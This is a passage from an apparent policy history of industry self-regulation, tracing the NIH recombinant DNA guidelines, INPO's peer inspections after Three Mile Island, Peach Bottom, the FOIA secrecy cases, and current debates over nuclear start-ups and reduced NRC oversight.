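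The guidelines also indirectly affected Genentech, which used its early money to fund insulin research in Herbert Boyer's university laboratory. Cloning the natural human gene would have required a P4 facility. Yi reports that Boyer had seen breaches derail other projects and wanted to avoid such a facility. He arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene instead. The guidelines did not cover this method, because they addressed the danger of unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA, and using an artificial gene removed much of that danger. In 1978 bacteria carrying the artificial gene produced human insulin.

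### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

Within six months of issuing the guidelines, the NIH saw that they needed changes. But Fredrickson and his colleagues had included no procedure for revising them, and lawsuits, hearings and departmental reviews delayed a new version until January 1979. This first revision took two and a half years, even though guidelines were in principle easier to amend than a statute.

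The new version exempted many experiments and lowered containment for others. Under its procedure for further changes, the NIH would publish each proposal, the advisory committee would debate it in public, and the director would decide. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, added fourteen members to the committee, six of them non-biologists. In January 1980 the NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted most K-12 work.

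Better evidence explains much of this. Experts on infection, whom the NIH had consulted too little in 1976, thought K-12 probably could not become an epidemic pathogen. Biologists also discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions called introns, which bacteria cannot remove, so a natural animal gene usually would not work in *E. coli*. Grace adds that DNA often moves between species in nature, which scientists did not know at the time of Asilomar. If similar combinations had long occurred in nature, laboratory ones were less likely to be uniquely dangerous.

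Commercial and scientific pressure grew over the same years. Researchers complained about delays, several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, and companies were forming around the technique. Yi links the relaxation to a wider movement for deregulation and private ownership of research. Both the evidence and the pressure favored relaxation, so the timing alone does not show how much each contributed.

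New knowledge about K-12 was a good reason to exempt experiments that used it, but a poor reason for the NIH's decision in November 1980 to stop requiring compliance documents for the remaining experiments, including those thought riskiest. The Office of Technology Assessment found that this decision essentially ended central monitoring, and considered it consistent with the traditional view that government should not interfere in basic science. A preference for scientific freedom seems to explain more of the decision than the evidence does.

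Pressure to loosen the guidelines sometimes failed. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium, and Allan Campbell proposed turning them into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17–3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### How much the guidelines achieved

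The safety record cannot show that the guidelines prevented an epidemic, because the feared organisms never appeared. If E. coli K-12 carrying foreign genes was almost always harmless, there would have been no epidemic even if every scientist had ignored the rules.

Compliance is also hard to measure. By 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations, none of which had threatened health or the environment. It would not conclude that compliance was good, because other violations might have gone unreported. A Senate committee had concluded that most researchers followed the guidelines conscientiously, but that some substituted their own judgement of what was safe.

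The guidelines were more useful as a way to make decisions under uncertainty. They let most research continue, required the people who wanted to do it to show that it was safe, and eventually gave outsiders a regular chance to object before the rules changed. Berg also credited them with improving laboratory habits, which Grace points out was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. These gains came mainly in publicly funded laboratories. Companies' compliance was voluntary, which the Office of Technology Assessment judged to be the guidelines' most significant short-term weakness. It doubted that an agency devoted to promoting research would act aggressively to correct this.

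### Existing regulators take over

Companies eventually needed permission to sell their products, which gave other agencies leverage over them. In 1978 Califano had asked regulators to use their existing powers over private firms. By 1980 the FDA had decided to require a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even if it was identical to an approved drug.

In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy extended this approach in its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework created no new agency and relied mainly on existing laws. The FDA would oversee foods and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and certain microbes, and the Department of Agriculture plants and plant pests. A company that ignored the NIH could now lose access to its market. But a privately funded laboratory with nothing to sell could still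 fall outside these product laws, a gap that mattered again once companies began making DNA to order.

Morgan's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* describes the advisory committee's uncertainty about its own job as these agencies took on oversight. Reviewing human gene therapy became its new job, and by December 1996 it had considered 149 proposals to put genes into patients. The FDA also reviewed such trials, so NIH director Harold Varmus proposed that year to abolish the committee. After objections, the NIH instead cut it from 25 members to 15. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's role in reviewing gene therapy trials, renamed it, and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies more broadly. The guidelines themselves stayed in force for institutions that took NIH money.

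## Three Mile Island and how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works, 1979–1988

The NIH could not apply its rules to private companies. The US government had far more power over nuclear utilities, because nobody could run a commercial reactor without a federal licence and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could order a plant to shut down. But before 1979 the NRC paid much closer attention to a plant's equipment than to the people who ran it.

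### What the accident exposed

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve on one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, opened to let off pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped through it. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The control-room instruments did not make clear that the valve was still open, and the operators thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

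The operators' training had done little to prepare them for this. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes the standards of the time. To get a licence, an operator needed a high-school education, two years' experience in power plants and one year in a nuclear plant. The pass mark in the exam was 70%, and candidates who only just passed did not have to take further training. Courses covered daily routines and minor malfunctions, but not major accidents.

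The NRC was only a few years old. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, a conflict much like the one the NIH faced over recombinant DNA. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) says AEC officials wanted to protect the public without imposing rules that would hold back the industry. They set qualifications for operators, but much of a licence review concerned the site, the construction plans and the safety features. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) says the agency began to focus on training plant staff after Three Mile Island.

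Utilities also lacked a dependable way to warn one another. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The operators at Three Mile Island never received a clear warning about the incident.

Staffing at Three Mile Island was thin too. In March 1979 about 320 people worked on the station's undamaged reactor, with 11 on each shift. By 1984 it had more than 900, with 23 on each shift. These figures come from a 1984 article by Philip Clark, who headed the company that ran the station after the accident. The article appears in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* (2022).

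### The Kemeny Commission and the founding of INPO

President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. In its October 1979 report, the commission argued that meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety, so the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence".

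They asked the industry for a programme that would set standards for management and operating procedures and carry out independent evaluations. They also wanted someone to collect and analyse operating experience from every nuclear plant and pass the lessons on quickly. They said each company should have its own safety group reporting to senior managers, and that managers should set deadlines for resolving safety questions and penalise people who missed them.

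Many utilities were local monopolies whose prices a state agency controlled, so they could charge customers for safety work only if the agency agreed. The Kemeny Commission recommended that these agencies consider whether their decisions were discouraging safety improvements.

The commissioners wanted stronger government regulation as well. They found that the NRC lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively and proposed restructuring it. They expected the restructured agency to set strict standards, so the industry's programme was meant to add to federal regulation rather than replace it.

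By then the utilities had already acted. Their *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed a body that would set industry-wide benchmarks, conduct independent evaluations and help operators share experience. INPO says the Kemeny Commission influenced the decision to create it, but the Commission's report already described it as "recently created". Both can be true, because the utilities knew about the investigation months before it ended and had good reason to act before the government told them to.

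INPO is a not-for-profit corporation based in Atlanta and funded by its members. According to the NRC report, every organisation with a licence to build or run a US commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme never had the advantage of full membership, because companies could stay out.

### From a visit to a corrective action

INPO's chapter on its methods in the NRC report describes current practice, some of which is much newer than the 1980s. Continuous monitoring between visits, for instance, began in 2014.

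The process starts with standards, which INPO calls performance objectives and criteria. They cover 15 areas of a plant's work and go beyond what the law requires. Member companies help write them, but INPO makes no allowance for any one company's difficulties. If a labour agreement makes a standard hard to meet, the company has to resolve the problem.

A team visits each plant about every two years. The larger visits have traditionally involved 18 to 25 people and follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body the industry formed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The smaller visits in between vary with how well the plant is doing. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and utilities lend it others for 18 to 24 months at a time. It also expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025.

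These borrowed inspectors know how plants currently work, and they take ideas back to their own plants. They also have an interest in finding problems, because an accident at the plant they are visiting would hurt their own employer. But they may hesitate to criticise people who could one day inspect them.

Suppose, for example, that control-room crews at a plant have stopped following written procedures closely. Before visiting, the INPO team studies the plant's record of equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns. At the plant, the team watches a crew respond to a simulated loss of cooling water. The crew skips a check that would have revealed a stuck valve, and the supervisor says nothing.

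The team now looks for the cause. It watches other crews, finds the same habit and learns that the plant's instructors have not been correcting it. An INPO executive interviewed in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) says the team then writes up an "area for improvement", which documents the problem and its causes, and INPO works with the plant on a remedy. In this case, the plant might retrain its crews and instructors and require supervisors to stop any exercise in which someone skips a step. INPO could send a specialist from a plant that handles such training well.

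Before leaving, the team also meets the utility's chief executive to report its findings. It may add impressions it cannot yet prove, such as a sense that managers dislike hearing bad news. The plant receives a written report and an overall score from 1 (best) to 5. INPO later checks whether the plant has made the changes.

If nothing improves, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, the utility's board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, but it cannot fine the utility or close the plant.

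### The chief executives' meeting

INPO also uses the scores to put chief executives under pressure from one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes a private session at the chief executives' annual conference. INPO's president showed them the latest score for each plant, along with the name of its utility. An executive whose plant had scored badly had to sit among people whose businesses that plant was putting at risk.

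Such embarrassment could get problems fixed when an engineer's report could not, because the meeting gave the chief executive a personal reason to act. He has the money and authority to fix problems, which a plant manager may lack even when he knows exactly what is wrong.

However, the same executives control INPO. Its board consists of its own chief executive and the heads of member companies, so the people it judges also approve its budget and elect its president. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders reviews its work but has no power over INPO. The arrangement depends on most chief executives wanting INPO to be strict with other companies and accepting the same treatment for their own.

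### Training and incident reports

Three Mile Island had exposed weak training, and INPO responded by accrediting training programmes. INPO staff evaluate a plant's programme, and a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to approve it. Gallier reports that five members hear each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The board reviews each programme every six years and can place it on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

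A 1993 federal training rule gives accreditation legal weight. The rule requires systematic training for nine categories of plant worker, and the NRC treats an accredited programme as consistent with it. A plant on probation has not necessarily broken the law, since INPO's standard is higher than the legal minimum. But if the board withdraws accreditation, the utility has to explain the withdrawal to the NRC, which can inspect the plant and issue orders.

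The reporting system deals with the failure to pass on warnings. Plants send INPO reports of equipment failures and mistakes, the most urgent within six working days. INPO looks for lessons that apply to other plants and sends alerts to its members. The two most serious kinds of alert contain recommendations that all members must act on, and visiting teams check that they have.

If this system had existed in 1977, Davis-Besse would have reported its stuck valve to INPO. INPO could have told every plant with a similar reactor how to recognise the problem and warned operators not to cut back the emergency cooling. The next INPO team to visit Three Mile Island could then have tested a crew on the problem in a simulator.

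### What an accident elsewhere costs a utility

Nuclear utilities share more than a reputation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, they also share the bill for a serious accident. The owner of the damaged reactor first draws on $500 million of private liability insurance. If claims exceed that, each large reactor in the country owes up to about $158 million. If a court finds that the total may still fall short, each reactor can owe a further 5%, or about $7.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the NRC's current figures give:

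$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

A company with ten reactors could therefore owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at a plant it had nothing to do with.

Companies pay the same levy for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one, so the levy does not directly reward a company for taking care at its own plant. But it gives every company a reason to worry about how the others run theirs, and INPO lets them act on that worry.

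The Act also weakens the incentive by capping the industry's liability at the same $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage beyond that. Trout calls it "charity hazard" when the prospect of a government rescue limits what a firm stands to lose.

The shared bill was probably a weaker motive when INPO began. The original Act provided only about $560 million of cover for each reactor, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. Today's first layer of insurance would cover seven times that amount. In 1979 utilities probably had more to fear from public hostility and from the government closing or restricting their plants.

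### How the insurer uses INPO's reports

The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), gives INPO's findings a direct financial effect. Utilities that belong to both bodies have told INPO to send NEIL its evaluation reports. NEIL checks the reports for problems that might affect whether it can insure a plant. INPO says its evaluations also affect what members pay.

The NRC requires utilities to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up the reactor after an accident. A company that INPO suspended would presumably have no current evaluation to show NEIL, so it might struggle to get cover on acceptable terms.

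An insurer can reward a customer for being careful only if it can tell how careful the customer is. NEIL can learn this from people who have spent days inside the plant on behalf of INPO, an organisation the customer helps to run.

### The agreement between INPO and the NRC

INPO wanted to work with the NRC without becoming its agent. Their memorandum of agreement lets the NRC see certain INPO documents and data, attend meetings of the accrediting board and, if the utility consents, observe plant evaluations. The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects, which saves utilities from reporting it twice.

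INPO does not routinely share its findings with the NRC. If its staff find something the law requires a utility to report, they first tell the utility's managers so that the company can report it. If the company fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO's policy is to make sure the NRC hears about it. INPO and its members can keep poor performance confidential if it breaks no rule.

| | NRC | INPO |
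|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The government | INPO, with its members |
| Who checks compliance | Government inspectors | INPO staff and people from other plants |
| Who sees the results | The public, in most cases | Mainly the utility and its insurer; chief executives also see each other's scores |
| What happens to a plant that fails | Penalties, orders or closure | Pressure from other executives, higher insurance costs, possible suspension |

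### Peach Bottom, 1985–1988

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran two working reactors at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was an example of a utility that did not respond to INPO. In December 1985 INPO concluded that the plant's performance was still declining, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. The group took its information from *The Nuclear Monitor*.

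INPO's team had counted 431 shortfalls, about a third of them in staff performance. It found problems in operations, maintenance, housekeeping and radiation protection, and it caught some junior operators reading unauthorised material. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". He warned that its poor radiation controls might let contamination spread beyond the site, and he predicted that the pattern would continue.

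INPO had identified the problem, traced it to the staff's conduct and raised it with the head of the company. In the invented example, the chief executive would have intervened at this point, but Peach Bottom kept running for another fourteen months without improving enough.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both Peach Bottom reactors to shut down. TMIA (2019) blames misconduct by operators and by the company. The best-known offence is named in the title of a later NRC memo, *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Licensed Operators Sleeping on Duty* (Lieberman, 1989). These operators were responsible for the reactors, so sleeping on duty was more serious than the reading that INPO had reported in 1985.

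After the shutdown, the company could not sell electricity from Peach Bottom until it had persuaded the NRC that the plant was safe. Before, it had been able to accept INPO's criticism, promise to improve and go on selling electricity. The company submitted a restart plan in November 1987. The NRC invited Pennsylvania and Maryland to comment on it and held public meetings in both states.

On 11 January 1988, INPO declared the company's plan inadequate. Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", as TMIA quotes him, and blamed the shift workers' behaviour on a major breakdown in management. He had said much the same to the chairman two years earlier, but this time the regulator was deciding whether the company could reopen its plant.

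The company's president, John Austin, forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC on 29 January. In his covering note, Austin (1988) claimed that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". This was true in one sense, since INPO had been complaining about Peach Bottom for years, but that history did not help the company's case. Austin resigned on 3 February, 23 days after the date of Pate's letter.

In October 1988 Philadelphia Electric Company was still trying to convince the NRC that the plant was ready to restart, as its *Report on the Restart Review Panel's Assessment of Readiness for Restart* (1988) shows. The following April, Lieberman concluded that the investigators' findings about inattentive operators and what managers knew did not justify further enforcement.

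### Whether peer pressure needed the regulator

Rees took his title from the idea that every nuclear utility is a hostage of the others, because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. He argues that this shared danger helped INPO build a common professional standard, which managers came to care about for its own sake. But he also thinks INPO's persuasion worked because a utility that refused to listen might eventually face the NRC, which could shut down its plants.

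Peach Bottom supports the second part of his argument. INPO gave the company much the same message in 1986 and 1988, and the company's president left only after the second. The main difference between the two occasions was the NRC's order. The case also counts against Clark's claim, in a 1984 article reprinted by ANS Nuclear Cafe, that utilities did not need outside pressure to spend enough on safety because running their plants well was in their own interest. Philadelphia Electric had that interest and still let Peach Bottom deteriorate.

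But the existence of a regulator was not enough. The company's managers presumably knew that the NRC could close Peach Bottom in 1986, but they may have doubted that it would do so over slack behaviour that had not yet caused an accident. After March 1987 no US utility could assume that the NRC would overlook such behaviour, so Peach Bottom may have made INPO's warnings more persuasive at other plants.

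INPO also seems to have contributed something the NRC did not. Nine months of shutdown alone had not removed the company's president. INPO could judge senior managers more freely because it evaluates how a company is run as well as whether a plant follows the rules. When the heads of other utilities, acting through INPO, said the fault lay at the top, Philadelphia Electric could not dismiss them as officials who did not understand the business. Still, a long shutdown is expensive, and Austin might have had to leave even without INPO.

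The order of events also shows a drawback of working privately. Pate sent his January 1986 warning to the company's chairman, who was free to ignore it. If people living near the plant had received it then too, they could have pressed the NRC to act more than a year before it did.

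## What the institute's secrecy and safety record show, 1989–2026

People who live beside a nuclear plant can read the NRC's inspection reports but not INPO's evaluations. Anyone who wants to know whether INPO has made American plants safer therefore has to rely mostly on figures that other bodies collect.

### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, which campaigned on nuclear power, asked the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act for INPO's reports on significant safety problems at individual plants and their causes. It did not ask for the plants' scores. Its lawyers came from the Public Citizen Litigation Group (*Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1990). INPO based the reports partly on frank accounts from plant workers, and had given them to the NRC on condition that nobody else saw them without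 INPO's consent.

The NRC refused, relying on the Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which had failed to reassure companies doing recombinant DNA work. The Act does not define "confidential". Since 1974 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had used a test from a case about concession businesses in national parks. Under that test, the government could withhold a company's information if releasing it would probably make such information harder to get in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

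The NRC struggled to meet this test. In 1987 a panel of appeals judges pointed out that the NRC could order utilities to hand over the reports, so it would not lose them if INPO stopped cooperating. The NRC could still argue that people would be less frank if they expected the reports to be published. In 1991 another panel asked for evidence of this, including testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether secrecy affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

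The full court then agreed to rehear the case, set aside the 1991 decision and ruled without waiting for that testimony. In the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), seven of the eleven judges adopted a simpler rule, under which information that a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could keep them secret. The majority thought it common sense that people would stop volunteering information if the government disclosed it.

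The campaigners warned that agencies and companies could now hide information by agreeing that companies would volunteer what the agency could have demanded. They alleged that this had already happened when the NRC dropped a plan to greatly expand mandatory reporting after INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The majority did not decide whether this was true, but held that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way gives the public the most information.

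Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented with three colleagues. She objected that a company could now make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that judges would no longer ask whether disclosure would do harm. She thought the public had a strong interest in INPO's reports because they would help show how well the NRC was doing its job.

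### How the Supreme Court widened the exemption

The 1992 rule had limited reach at first. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) explains that most other federal appeals courts kept using the older test, whether or not a company had volunteered the information.

In June 2019, the Supreme Court changed the law nationwide in a case about whether the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, could find out how much money each shop received through the federal food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Companies no longer had to show that disclosure would substantially harm their competitive position. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* notes that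 the new test closely follows the one the D.C. Circuit had adopted for INPO's reports.

The decision matters most for information that the NRC might demand. Before 2019, campaigners could urge the NRC to order utilities to hand over INPO's reports, because the agency could withhold compulsory information only if it passed the stricter test. A utility with a local monopoly might have found it hard to prove competitive harm. Now the NRC could probably withhold the reports even after ordering utilities to hand them over. The Court did not decide whether withholding requires a government promise of secrecy, so an agency that refused to make one might still be able to publish.

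Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three justices who partly dissented, would have required some genuine harm, whether or not it was to a company's competitive position. He thought the public's means of examining dealings between government and business "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". The campaigners in the INPO case made a similar complaint.

### Whether secrecy makes people candid

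Suppose a control-room operator tells an INPO analyst that his crew skipped a tedious check for months. INPO can then warn other plants to look for the same habit. But if he expects his account to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, he may say only that a pump failed. INPO's warning would then be less useful, and other crews might keep skipping the check.

Managers may also be more open with an inspector who will not embarrass them in public. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, wrote a post about INPO that drew a comment from someone who had evidently been through inspections by both. The commenter disliked INPO's inspections at least as much as the NRC's special ones, but recalled that staff would "bend over backwards to please INPO" and would fight the NRC when they thought a fight was justified. This is one anonymous recollection, and the staff may have been trying to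 please INPO because of its influence over their chief executive.

The NRC collects a good deal of information without secrecy. Operators must report any shutdown and any event that weakens a plant's safety, and the NRC publishes these reports, including descriptions of what happened. Operators may be more guarded in these reports than workers are when they talk to INPO. Outsiders cannot compare the two accounts, so they cannot tell how much INPO's secrecy increases candour.

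The case for secrecy is also stronger for accounts of mistakes than for plants' overall scores, because an account can identify the person who made the mistake even without naming them. A plant's score does not reveal who said what to the inspectors, so INPO could publish scores after a delay of several years without exposing any worker, although managers might then spend more effort arguing about their scores.

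Secrecy also prevents the public from checking the regulator. The INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier that the NRC gains confidence when it knows INPO is working with the industry on a problem. If the NRC then inspects a plant less, local people can see that inspections have fallen, but they cannot see INPO's reasons for thinking the plant is safe. Place also said that the industry had beaten INPO's target for reducing "consequential events", its term for events that may precede more serious ones, every year since 2020. Outsiders would need INPO's data to check this claim.

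### Why the improvement is hard to explain

US nuclear plants run better than they did when INPO began. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it could produce by running constantly at full power. The average for US reactors was below 60% in 1980 and has been around 90% since the early 2000s. Unplanned shutdowns and other significant events have become much rarer, and no US commercial plant has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

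INPO's supporters give it much of the credit. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects in 1998, nineteen years after it was founded. The researchers concluded that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is plausible, since a plant should have fewer breakdowns if its crews are well trained and learn about faults at other plants.

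Every US nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers have no American plants outside it to compare with its members' plants. The NRC also began paying more attention to training after Three Mile Island. If a plant's operators were better trained in 1985 than in 1979, INPO's inspectors and the NRC could both have been responsible.

The capacity factor is flawed evidence of INPO's success for other reasons too. Devanney considers INPO far more effective than the NRC, yet he attributes much of the 1980s rise to growing demand for electricity, because the industry had built more plants than it needed. Closing bad plants also raises the average. If nine reactors run at 90% and a tenth at 40%, the average is 85%. Closing the tenth raises it to 90%, even though the others have not improved.

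A high capacity factor does not prove safety either, because a company can keep a reactor running by maintaining it well or by putting off an inspection that would require a shutdown.

### What happened when half the plants changed hands

Electricity deregulation is a better comparison. From the late 1990s, some states stopped setting the prices power companies charged for generating electricity and let them compete instead. About half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the open market, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the change.

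Hausman compared the reactors that changed owners with those that did not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that yearly safety incidents fell from ten to six in the first group and from ten to eight in the second. She would credit the change of ownership with a reduction of two incidents, not four, because the other two would probably have disappeared anyway. This method works only if incidents in the two groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts. The groups' safety records did not differ significantly in 1996–98, before any of the transfers, which supports the comparison.

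An earlier version of the study, Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, covers 103 reactors and gives these estimates:

| Type of event | Change after transfer | Change for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| More serious NRC enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |

The right-hand column adjusts for the transferred reactors running more of the time, which gave them more opportunities for something to go wrong. The estimates in the middle column are imprecise, and for shutdowns and enforcement actions the data are also compatible with an increase of about 6%. Once Hausman adjusts for output, the reductions in both are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while the reduction in fires is significant only at the looser 10% level. Workers' total radiation exposure fell by an estimated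 25%, again with much uncertainty.

Hausman's explanation is financial. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses a great deal of profit whenever the plant stops. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Utilities with regulated prices could often pass some of a shutdown's cost on to customers, but the new owners could not, so they had more reason to prevent faults. One of them, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment between plants on the company jet to repair a generator.

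The study shows that INPO was not responsible for all of the industry's improvement. It does not measure INPO's effect, because both groups of reactors belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC throughout. It also suggests that many plants could still improve after two decades of peer pressure and federal inspection, since changing who bore the cost of a shutdown apparently brought further gains.

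Unsafe events became less common in both groups. Any benefit from INPO would be part of this decline, along with the benefits of NRC rules, better equipment and experience. Hausman studied only reactors that were still operating at the start of 2000, so the closure of bad plants before then cannot explain her results. The methods of a single large owner cannot explain them either, because the estimates for shutdowns, fires and enforcement changed little when she left out Exelon, which had 17 of the transferred reactors. Leaving out Exelon only partly tests the effect of consolidation, because other companies were also buying several plants and could share experts among them.

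In a summary of the published paper, Hausman (2014) warns that nobody can directly observe the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents were also less likely to have a large one. She adds that the new owners' incentives depended heavily on a regulator that could shut down an unsafe plant, because without one an owner might find it profitable to keep the plant running.

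### The hole at Davis-Besse

Counts of shutdowns and fires can miss a hazard that develops while a plant is running normally. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If it had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its coolant, as Three Mile Island had.

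The NRC had known that reactors of this type might have cracked nozzles. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for giving too much weight to the company's costs.

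FirstEnergy had a financial reason to avoid faults that would shut down the plant, but also to delay an inspection that would shut it down. A competitive electricity market strengthens both motives. The plant produced power reliably while the acid was eating through the lid, so neither its output nor its record of shutdowns would have revealed the danger.

INPO's teams had also been visiting Davis-Besse regularly. Either they missed one of the most serious safety failures since Three Mile Island, or they warned FirstEnergy about its maintenance or its managers' priorities and the company still did not find the corrosion in time. The NRC had to account for its decision in public, but INPO's evaluations were confidential, so the public could not hold INPO to account in the same way.

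Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years. The NRC ordered more thorough inspections of reactor lids and later paid more attention to safety culture, meaning how seriously a company's managers and staff take safety in daily decisions. INPO published principles on safety culture in 2004. Its definition makes nuclear safety the "overriding priority", which Devanney criticises because it leaves no room to consider costs. At Davis-Besse, however, the company and its regulator had both accepted extra risk to keep the plant running for about six more weeks.

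### Start-ups outside the institute

When INPO began, nuclear plants belonged to utilities, most of which expected to run large reactors for decades. By 2026 dozens of other companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, were planning new kinds of reactor, and most had never built one. INPO had a programme for reactor suppliers, but Camacho found that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot scheme that had joined it.

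Camacho asked all nine about their plans. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

Some of this hesitation is reasonable. Many of the start-ups have designs only on paper, and INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors. The companies also want to protect their designs, so INPO must sign confidentiality agreements with some of them before it can discuss their plans. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to regard INPO as red tape because they have not seen how it can make a plant more reliable.

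A start-up with one very small reactor may also have less to lose than a utility with ten large ones, and it may owe nothing towards the industry's shared accident bill, which falls on large reactors. It would still suffer from an accident elsewhere, because it needs investors and public permission to build. But if its own reactor had the accident, the established companies would probably bear much of the loss, which is the free-rider problem that universal membership had prevented.

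### Leaning on INPO while inspecting less

President Donald Trump issued four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. At the White House's direction, the NRC is shifting resources from oversight to licensing new reactors, according to Camacho. It also plans to inspect existing plants less often. NRC chair Ho Nieh has defended many of these plans by saying that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. He described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

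This argument is strongest for the existing plants, which all belong to INPO, but even there it leaves out how much INPO has relied on the NRC. INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom had little effect until the NRC closed the plant, and Hausman's findings also come from a period when owners had to fear a shutdown order. If the NRC inspects less, it may take longer to notice a company that ignores INPO.

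The argument is much weaker for companies that have not joined INPO. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, told Camacho it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Because the NRC is citing INPO as a reason to do less, a new plant could open with lighter federal inspection and no peer inspection.

INPO responds that an accident at any plant would endanger the whole industry, so newcomers should take part for everyone's sake, including their own. Place says INPO is willing to adapt, and has invited the newcomers to join a committee that advises INPO on what new plants need. By April 2026, INPO had 11 reactor suppliers in its programme, confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and early talks with another five. Place said these were together most of the leading companies in the new market.

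He also argues that much of what INPO knows applies to any reactor. People make mistakes in every kind of plant, and the equipment that turns heat into electricity is often similar even when the reactor design is new. INPO has already helped an unconventional gas-cooled plant in China move from construction to operation.

These are good reasons to join, but the supplier programme is not the same as membership for plant operators. Utilities traditionally bought reactors from suppliers and operated them. Many of the new developers want to own and operate their reactors, so the important question is whether they will let INPO's teams inspect the reactors once they are running.

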